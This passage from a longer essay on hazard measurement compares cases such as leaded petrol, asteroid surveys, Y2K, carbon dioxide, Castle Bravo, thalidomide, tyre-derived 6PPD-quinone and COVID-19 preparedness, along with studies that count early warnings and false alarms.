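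The geochemist Clair Patterson found the missing comparison by accident. He was using lead to calculate the age of the Earth and had to build a very clean laboratory because outside lead kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he estimated that Americans carried roughly a hundred times as much lead as people had before industry. Oil companies stopped funding him. Kehoe, like Gujarat's auditors, depended on clients who preferred low estimates. Many of the auditors falsified their results, but Kehoe could have produced low estimates without falsifying anything, through his choice of comparison.

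The first big cut in leaded petrol had little to do with measurements of lead's harm. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to control other pollutants. Lead ruined the converters, according to the University of Houston, so new cars needed unleaded fuel.

Researchers reliably measured the harm while refiners were already reducing the lead in petrol. A national health survey tested the blood of a large sample of Americans between 1976 and 1980 and found that the average lead level fell by 37 per cent over that period. Other changes, such as less lead solder in food cans, could have caused some of the fall, but it followed the decline in petrol lead closely enough to surprise officials who had thought petrol contributed little. In 1979 the psychiatrist Herbert Needleman also found that children with more lead in their baby teeth did worse on intelligence tests, even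 though none of them seemed ill.

These results came as the Reagan administration was considering weaker limits on lead in 1982. After seeing the evidence, the EPA tightened the limits instead, and in 1985 it ordered a cut of about 90 per cent in the lead allowed per gallon of leaded petrol. Refiners that moved quickly could sell their unused lead allowance to slower ones, much as factories later traded permits in Surat. The agency's economists calculated that the health benefits would greatly exceed the cost.

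Poorer countries took much longer to stop selling leaded petrol. A United Nations campaign began in 2002, when 117 countries still sold it, and the last of them, Algeria, stopped in July 2021. The harm was already known throughout this delay. Innospec, the last large manufacturer of the lead additive, pleaded guilty in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it.

Road vehicles stopped using leaded fuel 99 years after the first warning about it. The United Nations estimates that this prevents about 1.2 million early deaths a year. Many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel, which the United States aims to replace by the end of 2030. Lead poisoning remains unsolved. UNICEF estimated in 2020 that up to 800 million children had harmful levels of lead in their blood, from sources such as battery recycling, paint, cookware and adulterated spices.

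### Counting asteroids

People have always been exposed to asteroids, but the first warning came in 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed that an impact had killed the dinosaurs. Many people took the danger seriously only in July 1994, when astronomers watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks as large as the Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across within ten years, and it reached that goal a couple of years late.

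Astronomers can estimate how many asteroids remain undiscovered. Suppose a telescope survey conducted without using the existing catalogue detects 100 large asteroids, and 95 of them are already listed. The catalogue then probably holds about 95 per cent of the large asteroids that such a telescope can detect. This method overestimates how complete the catalogue is if some asteroids are hard for every telescope to detect, for instance because they spend most of their time close to the Sun. Astronomers correct for this by modelling where the undetected asteroids are likely to be.

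An asteroid a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 500,000 years on average, so before the search the chance of an impact in a given century was about 1 in 5,000. If astronomers have found 95 per cent of these asteroids, and none of those found is on course to hit within a century, only the remaining 5 per cent could hit, and the chance falls to about 1 in 100,000.

Most of the reduction in expected harm from asteroids came from learning that nearly all of the large ones will miss, not from deflecting any. In the other cases, measurement helped only if somebody then reduced the harm. If the census had found a large asteroid on course to hit, the estimated risk would have risen, but people would have had decades to respond.

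There may now be a way to prevent an asteroid impact. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour. Deflecting an asteroid that threatened the Earth would require the same kind of push, years in advance.

Hardly anybody loses money when astronomers look for asteroids, so the search never faced an opponent like the lead industry. It also had no customers to pay for it. NASA was spending only about $4 million a year on the search in 2009, and roughly $150 million a year on planetary defence a decade later. A 2005 law required NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but Congress did not provide enough money. By late 2025 astronomers had catalogued about 40,000 near-Earth asteroids, including more than 11,000 of the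 estimated 25,000 that are at least 140 metres across, a little under half. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the search, is due to launch by 2028.

The census is weakest for small objects. In 2013 a previously undetected asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. Long-period comets, which arrive from the outer solar system with little warning, are also missing from the census.

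Early measurements can also cause needless alarm. In February 2025 the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to 3.1 per cent, then fell almost to zero within days. A rise followed by a sharp fall is normal. If an asteroid could pass anywhere along a line 100 Earths long, and the Earth is on that line, the chance of a hit is 1 per cent. Better observations might shorten the line to 33 Earths, which raises the chance to 3 per cent if the Earth is still on it. One more observation usually shortens the line enough to exclude the Earth, and the chance disappears.

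### The year 2000 bug

Programmers of the 1960s saved expensive memory by storing years as two digits, which meant a computer might read 00 as 1900. One of them, Bob Bemer, warned about this in print in 1971. Few managers cared about such a distant problem until Peter de Jager's article *Doomsday 2000* appeared in Computerworld in 1993.

The Year 2000 computer bug was unusually easy to measure. An engineer could set a test system's clock to one minute before midnight on December 31, 1999, and see what happened. Everyone knew the deadline, and computer owners would bear most of the cost of a failure and feared lawsuits. These conditions were close to ideal for testing the claim that measuring a risk makes it more likely to be solved. People responded on a huge scale, and the consulting firm Gartner estimated the worldwide cost of repairs at between $300 billion and $600 billion.

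The year 2000 bug caused almost no dramatic failures on January 1, 2000. As with most predicted disasters that don't happen, it was unclear whether the repairs had worked or the danger had been small. The evidence is better than in most such cases because some countries hardly prepared and can be compared with those that did.

In 2005, the economist John Quiggin questioned how much Y2K repairs had achieved. Italy, Russia and South Korea had spent little and started late, and American officials had expected serious trouble in some of these countries. Yet all three fared about as well as the United States and Britain, as did many small businesses that had done nothing. If repairs had prevented nine tenths of the failures in well-prepared countries, the unprepared ones should have had about ten times as many failures per computer, but nobody found a gap that large.

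Defenders of the spending replied that countries that spent less often depended less on computers or had newer ones. They added that low spending did not always mean few repairs, because countries that started late could use corrected software that American companies had already paid to develop. They also argued that the big spenders looked more wasteful than they were, because some of the money went on new machines that firms would have bought soon anyway.

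Failures could also be easy to miss, especially for anyone who judged the repairs by whether aircraft crashed at midnight. Early in 2000, the bug caused a hospital computer in Sheffield to miscalculate the ages of pregnant women. It gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and staff did not discover the error until May.

Still, these answers don't explain why the worst-prepared countries had so little trouble. The bug was real, and test systems failed when engineers moved the clocks forward. There is a much weaker case for the predicted collapse of power grids and banks, and countries could probably have waited to fix many of the less important systems until they failed. Quiggin blames incentives for the excess. Managers would have no excuse if their systems crashed after years of warnings, but hardly anyone would notice if they spent too much. Strong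 incentives got the known problem fixed but also gave people a reason to exaggerate it.

Some of the Y2K repairs were temporary. To save time, programmers set some software to treat the years 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and a few of these systems failed in January 2020. A related limit will affect older computers in January 2038, when the counter that stores their time in seconds reaches its maximum value. Engineers have known about this limit for decades and have replaced many of the affected systems.

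### Carbon dioxide

The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that burning coal would warm the Earth, though he thought a warmer climate would be pleasant. Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, in March 1958. His first readings were about 313 parts per million. His readings had been rising for seven years when scientific advisers warned President Johnson about the climate in 1965. The record has continued since, apart from short breaks, including one in 2022 when lava cut the road to the observatory.

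Few hazards are measured with a better instrument than the rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide. Keeling's method was precise enough to show plants taking in carbon dioxide each summer and releasing it each winter. The monthly average at Mauna Loa passed 430 parts per million for the first time in May 2025. The Global Carbon Project, an international group of scientists, estimated that fossil fuels and cement would produce a record 38.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, 1.1 per cent more than in 2024.

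More precise readings would not remove the main obstacle, which the factories sharing a river also faced. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage worldwide and a country suffers 2 per cent of it, avoiding the tonne saves that country only $4. Damage also rises gradually with each tonne, so there is no sharp limit like the one that helped players cooperate in the threshold games.

The people who would pay for emissions cuts also far outnumber the makers of CFCs. They include almost everyone who drives, heats a home or buys steel, as well as coal, oil and gas companies, which cannot all switch to selling the replacement, as DuPont did. Countries have not created a way to enforce their promises. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2011, when its emissions were far above its target, and paid no penalty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, and the United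 States left for the second time in January 2026.

Still, there has been progress. The Global Carbon Project found that total emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by about 0.3 per cent a year over the last decade, compared with 1.9 per cent a year in the decade before. In 2025, the United Nations Environment Programme forecast 2.8°C of warming this century under current policies, down from between 3 and 3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement. Solar panels cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010, and more than one in five new cars sold in 2024 was electric. The curve at Mauna Loa has not yet flattened, and it won't until emissions fall to roughly what oceans and forests absorb, which is about half of present emissions.

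### Why carbon dioxide is different

| Hazard | First warning | First reliable measurement | Who had to pay | Remedy | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | 1974 | Ozone loss over Halley, published in 1985 | A few chemical companies, then their customers | Substitutes that the same companies could sell | 99.5% phased out, ozone recovering slowly |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | US blood survey, 1976–80 | Refiners and makers of the additive | Unleaded petrol | No road use, but still in some aircraft fuel |
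| Asteroids | 1980 | Surveys from the 1990s | Taxpayers, a small amount | Searching, and deflection if needed | Nearly all of the largest found, under half of those above 140 metres |
| Year 2000 bug | 1971 | Tests in the 1990s | The owner of each system | Corrected or new software | Solved |
| Carbon dioxide | 1965, from a prediction of 1896 | 1958 | Nearly everyone who uses fossil fuels | Cheap for electricity and cars, costly elsewhere | Still rising |

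Some of the successes began before the hazard had been fully measured. The United States banned CFC spray cans based on a calculation, and catalytic converters began to displace leaded gasoline before the blood survey was complete. But none of these hazards was solved without measurement. Blood tests stopped the Reagan administration from weakening the limits on lead, and air samples exposed the illicit CFC-11. Programmers needed tests to identify which systems would fail, and most of the progress on asteroids came from the census itself.

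Carbon dioxide shows that measuring a hazard is not enough to solve it. People foresaw the problem early and it developed slowly, so by Adams's law it should have been solved. With CFCs and leaded petrol, a small group of companies had to change, a cheap substitute existed, and somebody could enforce a rule. Carbon dioxide mostly lacks these advantages. The year 2000 bug needed no treaty because computer owners were protecting themselves.

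Five cases cannot show which of these conditions mattered most, since they tended to occur together. They also affect one another, because a cheap substitute can be a result of regulation as well as a reason for it. DuPont said in 1986 that it had no incentive to bring substitutes to market, but it moved quickly once it expected a ban.

Carbon dioxide offers a rough check, because conditions vary between industries. In Britain fewer than 20 large coal-fired power stations produced about 40 per cent of the electricity in 2012. Gas and wind could replace them, and from 2013 the government charged their owners an extra tax on carbon. The last one closed in September 2024. Airlines had the same measurements of carbon dioxide but no cheap substitute for jet fuel. Britain's aviation emissions fell sharply during the pandemic, but by 2024 they were at least as high as in 2012.

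## Case histories of harms that came as a surprise

A danger can surprise people even when somebody has looked for it. The planners of an American nuclear test in 1954 calculated where the fallout would land but relied on a false assumption. The company that made thalidomide tested the drug on animals but did not test its effects on embryos. Biologists near Seattle watched salmon die for years without knowing the cause. Governments had listed pandemics as a danger, and in 2019 an index ranked their readiness for one, but the ranking poorly predicted which of them would cope. Like the history of CFCs, these cases can show what people could have measured beforehand, but not how common each kind of surprise is.

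### Castle Bravo

The United States tested Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954. The explosion reached 15 megatons (15 million tons of TNT) instead of the expected 6, and the fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

The fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid made of lithium and deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. About 40 per cent of the lithium was lithium-6, according to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron can split lithium-6 into helium and tritium, an even heavier form of hydrogen. The tritium then fuses with deuterium, releasing a lot of energy and a fast neutron. In the usual account, which Nielsen repeats, the designers assumed that lithium-7 would stay inert. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and the neutron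 left over can split another lithium nucleus. The extra tritium supposedly more than doubled the size of the explosion.

Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). But they agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 in 1954. On the day of the test, a journal published one of the first estimates of how readily fast neutrons make tritium from it. The estimate covered only one of the possible routes and was about a seventh of the modern value. By July, a Los Alamos physicist had come close to the modern value, mostly by reanalysing existing measurements.

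However, modern computer models of the bomb show that lithium-7 added little to the yield. Scientists at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got a similar result with their own software. Bates and Chadwick suspect an error elsewhere, perhaps in how the designers expected materials to behave under extreme pressure, but they think we may never know the real reason. The detailed calculations are in an internal laboratory report, so outsiders can't easily check them. People had repeated a plausible explanation for decades without testing it, as they had with the Comet's square windows.

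The islanders suffered because of a different false assumption. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo*, a history written for the US Defense Department, explain that the planners expected debris at the top of the mushroom cloud to stay in the stratosphere until it was harmless, so they based their forecast on a column of debris 15 miles wide that reached only to the bottom of the stratosphere. The real cloud spread above that column to a width of about 100 miles, and large particles fell from it quickly. The planners had thought that anything falling from that height would take more than 12 hours to reach the ground, but dangerous fallout was reaching Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within 5 hours.

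The planners had tried to be cautious. They allowed for 12 hours of fallout instead of 6, included smaller particles than earlier forecasts had, and widened the danger zone by 15 degrees on each side instead of 10. But they applied all three margins to the column and left out the cloud above it, which produced most of the fallout.

The size of the explosion mattered less. Designers had warned the scientific leaders of the Bravo test 11 days beforehand that the yield could conceivably reach 15 megatons. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that Bravo would have contaminated the islands even at the expected yield. They point to a 7-megaton test later that spring, which also produced an enormous cloud.

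The planners had some warning before Bravo. After a 10.4-megaton test in November 1952, scientists could account for only about 5 per cent of the radioactive debris. Some concluded that the stratosphere had trapped the rest. Harold Plank, who had directed the aircraft that sampled the cloud, reported in July 1953 that debris might have fallen from its top, but the planners treated the question as having no practical importance. After Bravo, scientists hastily arranged to sample seawater over a wide area and used the results to map the fallout from another test. The same method might have found some of the missing debris in 1952.

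Not every available measurement would have helped. Lieutenant Colonel Lulejian, an air force officer, later said that scaling up the fallout from a small test in Nevada would have shown that the islands were in danger. Kunkle and Ristvet reply that naval scientists had tried this months before Bravo, and that the resulting map put the inhabited islands well outside the dangerous area.

Kunkle and Ristvet's defence of the planners deserves some caution. Kunkle worked at Los Alamos, Ristvet worked at a Defense Department agency, and they relied heavily on records that the test's organisers had kept partly to protect the government from legal claims. But they reject the government's 1954 excuse that the wind had changed unexpectedly, and blame the forecast instead.

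About 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation. The Americans took about two days to evacuate Rongelap, and many of its children later developed thyroid tumours. Fallout also landed on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, whose radio operator died that September. Public anger about the test contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

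### The calculation that the air would not burn

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote the 1946 study of whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would produce with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses were always greater, the reaction would die out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei would react almost every time they touched. Even with this assumption, the energy losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The one result that worried them, quoted in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, was that at very high temperatures the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But no bomb they were considering could have heated enough air to such temperatures, and in a large volume of hot air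 another kind of energy loss would have helped stop the reaction.

The physicists dealt with their ignorance better than Bravo's planners did. They replaced an unknown number with about the most dangerous value it could have, while the planners added modest margins to a forecast that left out the main source of fallout. Still, the physicists could not be sure they had thought of everything, and they warned that "some other less simple mode of burning" might be possible, as quoted on the historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog. In 1979 two Livermore scientists ruled out ignition more firmly, calculating that burning the oceans would take both a bomb of 20 million megatons and 20 times as much deuterium as the oceans contain.

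Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime bomb project, reportedly said that he would have cancelled the first test if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. The physicist Adrian Kent tells the story in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. The 1946 paper contains no such odds. Odds based on a calculation also leave out the chance that the calculation is wrong.

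### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. An overdose of older sleeping pills could easily kill, but laboratory animals survived enormous doses of thalidomide, so the company promoted it as exceptionally safe. It went on sale in 46 countries, and many women took it for morning sickness, although nobody had properly tested whether it could harm an embryo.

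The idea that a drug could harm a foetus was not new. In 1952 an American doctor had reported malformed foetuses after women took the drug aminopterin to end their pregnancies, and by the late 1950s some drug companies were testing new products on pregnant animals. Grünenthal did not do these tests, which the law did not require.

A company that tested thalidomide only on rats or mice could easily have missed the harm and concluded in good faith that the drug was safe, because it rarely causes malformations in those animals. George Somers, a pharmacologist at the drug's British distributor, did not give it to pregnant rabbits until 1962, when he found that their young had deformed limbs.

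Monitoring the pregnancies of women who took the drug would have been more reliable. In December 1961 the Australian obstetrician William McBride reported severe malformations in almost 20 per cent of babies whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy, compared with a usual rate of about 1.5 per cent. At a rate of 20 per cent, a doctor who monitored 20 such pregnancies would have had a 93 per cent chance of seeing at least two severely malformed babies. The typical malformation, hands or feet attached almost directly to the body, was so rare that two cases would have been very suspicious.

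That rarity also helped doctors eventually discover the harm. A children's clinic in Hamburg had seen no such babies in the ten years before 1959. It saw one in 1959, 30 in 1960 and 154 in 1961. Some doctors suspected fallout from nuclear tests. When the Hamburg paediatrician Widukind Lenz asked mothers what they had taken while pregnant, only about a fifth mentioned thalidomide. When he then asked about it by name, about half said they had taken it, because many had thought the pills too harmless to mention before. Lenz warned Grünenthal in mid-November 1961, and the company withdrew the drug later that month after a newspaper reported his suspicions.

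Thalidomide caused malformations in about 10,000 babies worldwide, and roughly 40 per cent of them died around the time of birth. Nobody knows how many pregnancies it ended. If the drug had caused only miscarriages, which are common anyway, doctors might have taken much longer to notice.

The United States had few cases because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. She had read a British doctor's letter linking the drug to nerve damage in adults, which led her to ask the American distributor to show that it would not harm a foetus, a risk that was then unknown.

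In October 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling them and to report harmful side effects afterwards. Previously, a company could start selling a drug if the agency did not object in time. Requiring proof that a drug worked would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The FDA's 1966 guidelines on testing drugs in pregnant animals addressed the risk of birth defects more directly. Britain set up a committee to review the safety of new drugs and, in 1964, a system for doctors to report suspected side effects.

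The new rules had drawbacks too. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the American law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients each year. His critics replied that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. If he was right, some patients died because they never got a useful drug, but they were harder to identify than the children harmed by thalidomide.

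### Salmon killed by tyre dust

Coho salmon return from the Pacific to spawn in the streams where they hatched. From the late 1990s, biologists surveying restored streams around Seattle found adults swimming in circles, gasping at the surface and dying within hours, often before laying their eggs. In some streams, between 40 and 90 per cent of the returning fish died this way. The deaths followed rain, so the biologists suspected runoff from roads. They could not explain the deaths by disease, warm water, lack of oxygen or pesticides.

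Julann Spromberg, Jenifer McIntyre and colleagues reported in 2015 that all the adult coho they put in runoff from a busy road died. A laboratory mixture of the metals and oil compounds known to be in the runoff killed none. When they filtered the runoff through sand, compost and bark, the fish survived. So they had a remedy before anyone knew which chemical was killing the fish. But a city can't easily filter all its rainwater, and regulators can't restrict a chemical that nobody has identified.

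In December 2020, Zhenyu Tian, Edward Kolodziej and colleagues identified a chemical from tyres that kills coho salmon. They soaked tyre rubber particles in water and found that the water killed young coho. They then repeatedly separated its roughly 2,000 chemicals into smaller groups and tested each group on fish, until one unfamiliar substance made up most of what remained. Its formula was like that of 6PPD, a tyre preservative, but with two fewer hydrogen atoms and two more oxygen atoms. The team exposed 6PPD to ozone and produced the same substance, now called 6PPD-quinone.

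Tyre makers add 6PPD because it reacts with ozone before the ozone can crack the rubber, but that reaction also creates the poison. Testing 6PPD alone could have missed this, and so could testing its product on another species, because chum salmon, a close relative of coho, survive it. Exposing coho to runoff would have revealed the danger much earlier, but testers would have needed a reason to choose coho. Even the first estimate of the lethal dose was about eight times too high, and the team corrected it in 2022 after getting a purer standard to measure against.

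Since then, people have measured the problem faster than they have reduced it. The Yurok, Port Gamble S'Klallam and Puyallup tribes asked the EPA to ban 6PPD in tyres. The agency agreed in 2023 to begin work on a rule, as Earthjustice's *EPA Grants Tribal Nations’ Petition to Restrict 6PPD in Tires* reports. It next requested information in November 2024 through an *Advance Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on 6PPD and Its Transformation Product, 6PPD-quinone*, which imposed no restrictions. In December 2024 the agency ordered companies to submit their unpublished safety studies.

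The EPA has also drafted a standard test for the chemical in water and set levels that indicate a danger to fish, according to Maven's Notebook's *From roadways to waterways* (2026). SeafoodSource's *US lawmakers propose federal 6PPD task force* reports that Congress authorised $6.2 million for research in February 2026 and that lawmakers have since proposed a federal task force. Tyre makers still use 6PPD. A replacement would have to keep tyres from cracking without creating another poison, and the companies that would pay for it don't bear the loss of the salmon.

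### COVID-19 and the preparedness index

A pandemic was a known danger in 2019. Britain's national risk register ranked pandemic flu among the country's most serious threats, and SARS, a disease caused by another coronavirus, had killed nearly 800 people in 2003. In October 2019 Johns Hopkins University helped run an exercise in which an imaginary new coronavirus killed 65 million people. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard, 2020) calls COVID-19 a creeping crisis, one that develops in view of authorities who do too little about it. The paper notes that New York's mayor was telling people to keep going to restaurants even after the first deaths on the American West Coast.

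Part of the surprise was that people could spread the virus before they felt ill. Another part was which countries coped. The same month as the exercise, Johns Hopkins, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100, based on 140 questions that researchers answered from public information such as laws and emergency plans. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th.

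By the end of 2020, the United States had recorded about 350,000 deaths from COVID-19 and New Zealand had recorded 25. The American death rate per person was about 200 times as high. Vietnam, with nearly 100 million people, had recorded 35 deaths. The ranking was right about some of its top ten, since Australia, Thailand and South Korea had few deaths that year.

The index measured countries' capacities on paper better than it predicted how they would respond to an outbreak. It gave the United States 98.2 for detecting and reporting outbreaks, but in February 2020 most of the country's public health laboratories could not test for the coronavirus for weeks because the government's test kits had a faulty component. The index had also ranked the United States 175th for access to health care, but the country's first place overall hid this weakness. The index's publishers had warned that no country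 was fully prepared.

Comparing the index with recorded deaths can make the index look worse than it is, because poorer countries tend to have younger populations and record fewer of their deaths. Suppose two countries each have a million people, and a disease kills 5 per cent of infected people over 65 and 0.1 per cent of everyone else.

| | Prepared country | Unprepared country |
|---|---|---|
| People infected | 300,000 | 600,000 |
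| Share of people over 65 | 20% | 5% |
| Actual deaths | 3,240 | 2,070 |
| Recorded deaths | 3,240 | 690, if it records a third |
| Deaths if 20% were over 65 | 3,240 | 6,480 |

The prepared country had half as many infections but records nearly five times as many deaths, because its population is older. It would have had half as many deaths if the two populations were equally old.

Jorge Ledesma and colleagues corrected for both problems in a 2023 study in BMJ Global Health. They found that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, although the United States still did much worse than expected from its score. Some of the team had helped produce the index. High-scoring countries also tended to be rich and get vaccines early, which could account for part of the link.

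Other studies found the index less useful. Enoch Abbey and colleagues (2020) compared mostly rich countries, where age and missing records distort the figures less, and found that the index poorly predicted how they did in the first months. A 2022 Lancet study of 177 countries, by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, adjusted for age and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infections or deaths per infection. Countries where people trusted each other and their government more had fewer infections. If trust was the cause, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level could have prevented about 40 per cent of infections.

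The index probably captured some real differences between rich and poor countries but was a weak guide to which rich countries would do well. Trust may just go along with other advantages, so it might not be a better target. Countries could also plan for the wrong disease. Britain's official inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for influenza and had not planned properly to stop a new virus through testing and contact tracing. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021.

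### Four kinds of surprise

| Case | Why it was a surprise | A check that was possible earlier | Cost before people understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle Bravo | False assumption about fallout | Searching the sea for the debris missing in 1952 | About 665 islanders overexposed, one fisherman dead |
| Thalidomide | Untested effect | Following pregnant women who took it, or testing rabbits | About 10,000 babies harmed |
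| 6PPD-quinone | Visible harm with no known cause | Exposing coho to road runoff | Over 20 years of salmon deaths |
| COVID-19 | Known danger, wrong yardstick | Testing plans and kits in realistic exercises | Millions of deaths, an unknown share of them avoidable |

Whether these harms were unknown unknowns depends on whose knowledge counts. The people of Rongelap and the mothers who took thalidomide had no reason to imagine the danger, so it was an unknown unknown to them. But the planners of the bomb test had dismissed a report of debris falling from high in the cloud, and pharmacologists already knew that drugs could harm an embryo. 6PPD-quinone is the only case here in which, as far as we know, nobody had the specific danger in mind, though the dead fish had been visible for two decades before the chemical was identified.

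People can offer a reward only for addressing a danger they know about, but a law can make a company pay for any harm its product turns out to cause. Grünenthal agreed in 1970 to pay 100 million marks to affected children. West Germany's medicines law of 1976 went further, making drug companies liable for serious harm from their products even if they could not have foreseen it. That liability gives companies a reason to search for dangers that no one has listed.

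Liability would have done much less in the other cases. Nobody could have sued a tyre company over the salmon before 2020, because nobody knew tyres were killing them. Bravo's planners worked for a government that could delay or limit compensation, and no country could have paid for the harm from a pandemic. A penalty also doesn't correct a wrong forecast if the forecasters are confident in it.

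## Systematic counts: how often harm was foreseen and how much was not

Defenders of either claim can pick an example that supports it, such as the ozone layer for the measurement claim or thalidomide for the surprise claim. A fairer test is to set a rule for choosing cases and then count every case that meets it.

Counting from warnings can give a very different result from counting from harms. Suppose experts warn of 20 dangers, 15 of which prove real, and 60 real dangers emerge in total, including those 15. Three quarters of the warnings were right, but the experts missed 45 of the 60 real dangers. Evidence that most warnings come true does not refute the claim that harms come as a surprise, because that claim is about the dangers experts missed.

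### Early warnings and late action

*Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001) collects histories of 14 hazards, including asbestos, benzene, radiation and overfishing, that specialists wrote for the European Environment Agency. Each specialist had to date the first credible scientific warning, describe what regulators did about it, and work out the costs and benefits.

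*Twelve late lessons*, the summary chapter of the European Environment Agency's book, reports that years or decades passed between the warning and effective action in many of the histories, and more than a century in some. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896, and the first clear warning about asbestos from 1898. The agency's director wrote in the preface that a lack of political will seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information.

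The summary chapter also identifies harms that nobody foresaw, including the damage that CFCs did to the ozone layer. Doctors who prescribed DES, a synthetic oestrogen, to pregnant women did not expect it to harm the women's children. Nobody expected that TBT, a chemical in paint for ships' hulls, would build up in animals at the top of the food chain.

The agency distinguishes institutional ignorance, where somebody has the relevant information but decision-makers do not, from societal ignorance, where nobody has it. It finds institutional ignorance in most of the 14 histories and societal ignorance in many. Officials can also prolong ignorance by not investigating. Britain identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, and its agriculture ministry relied on the belief that cows did not pass it to their calves. A study to check this did not begin until 1989, and it eventually found that cows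 could pass the disease to their calves.

The sample leans heavily towards neglected warnings because the editors were looking for them. A hazard that regulators acted on promptly would not have counted as a late lesson, and one that was still undiscovered could not have been included. The 2013 sequel has the same bias. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) explains that the editors chose topics with advice from several scientific bodies, and that most cases in both volumes are unheeded warnings. Nine chapters of the sequel cover such failures in public health, including leaded petrol and second-hand smoke. Many authors had been closely involved in their subjects, including Joe Farman, who wrote the 2001 chapter on the ozone layer.

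The choice of date also affects the count. CFCs, for example, count as an unforeseen danger until 1974 and as a known problem afterwards. The 1898 warning about asbestos concerned lung damage from dust, and miners dug up nearly all the world's asbestos after it. Counted from that date, asbestos looks like a neglected warning. But scientists did not firmly link asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs, until 1960, and the agency's director writes that asbestos took people by surprise.

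The agency thinks regulators could have limited some of the surprises without foreseeing them. Chemists knew from the start that the industrial chemicals CFCs and PCBs would last a long time and spread widely. Any harm they caused would therefore be hard to reverse. Regulators could have screened out such chemicals without knowing about the ozone layer, though they would also have rejected some long-lasting chemicals that were harmless.

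### Alarms that critics called false

The 2001 volume included no examples of false alarms. The editors had asked industry representatives for some but found none suitable. For the sequel, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases in which someone had alleged that regulators overreacted. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 per cent, that the suspected risk was not real.

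| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
| No regulator had acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin and cancer |

Four false alarms out of 88 is about 5 per cent, but the share depends on how the other categories are counted. Among the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classed as either real or false, one in eight was false. If all the unresolved risks proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36 out of 88, or 41 per cent.

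The definition suits a study of regulation better than a study of warnings. Large studies found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, but Hansen and Tickner do not count the scare as a false alarm because no regulator restricted the vaccine, even though vaccination rates in Britain fell. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that Hansen and Tickner used questionable criteria to label highly uncertain risks as real. For example, they count monosodium glutamate as a real risk, although the US Food and Drug Administration regards the flavour enhancer as generally safe.

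Most of the 88 cases came from a few books and websites, largely by critics of regulation. The review is therefore good evidence that these critics' lists are unreliable, but it cannot show what share of all warnings prove false. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are much rarer than neglected warnings. Their comparison does not support this, because *Late lessons* is a deliberate collection of neglected warnings, while the alleged false alarms had to pass a strict test.

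A false alarm can also have been reasonable when it was raised. In January 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the virus behind the 1918 pandemic, and no new flu strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then doctors had reported 107 cases and six deaths.

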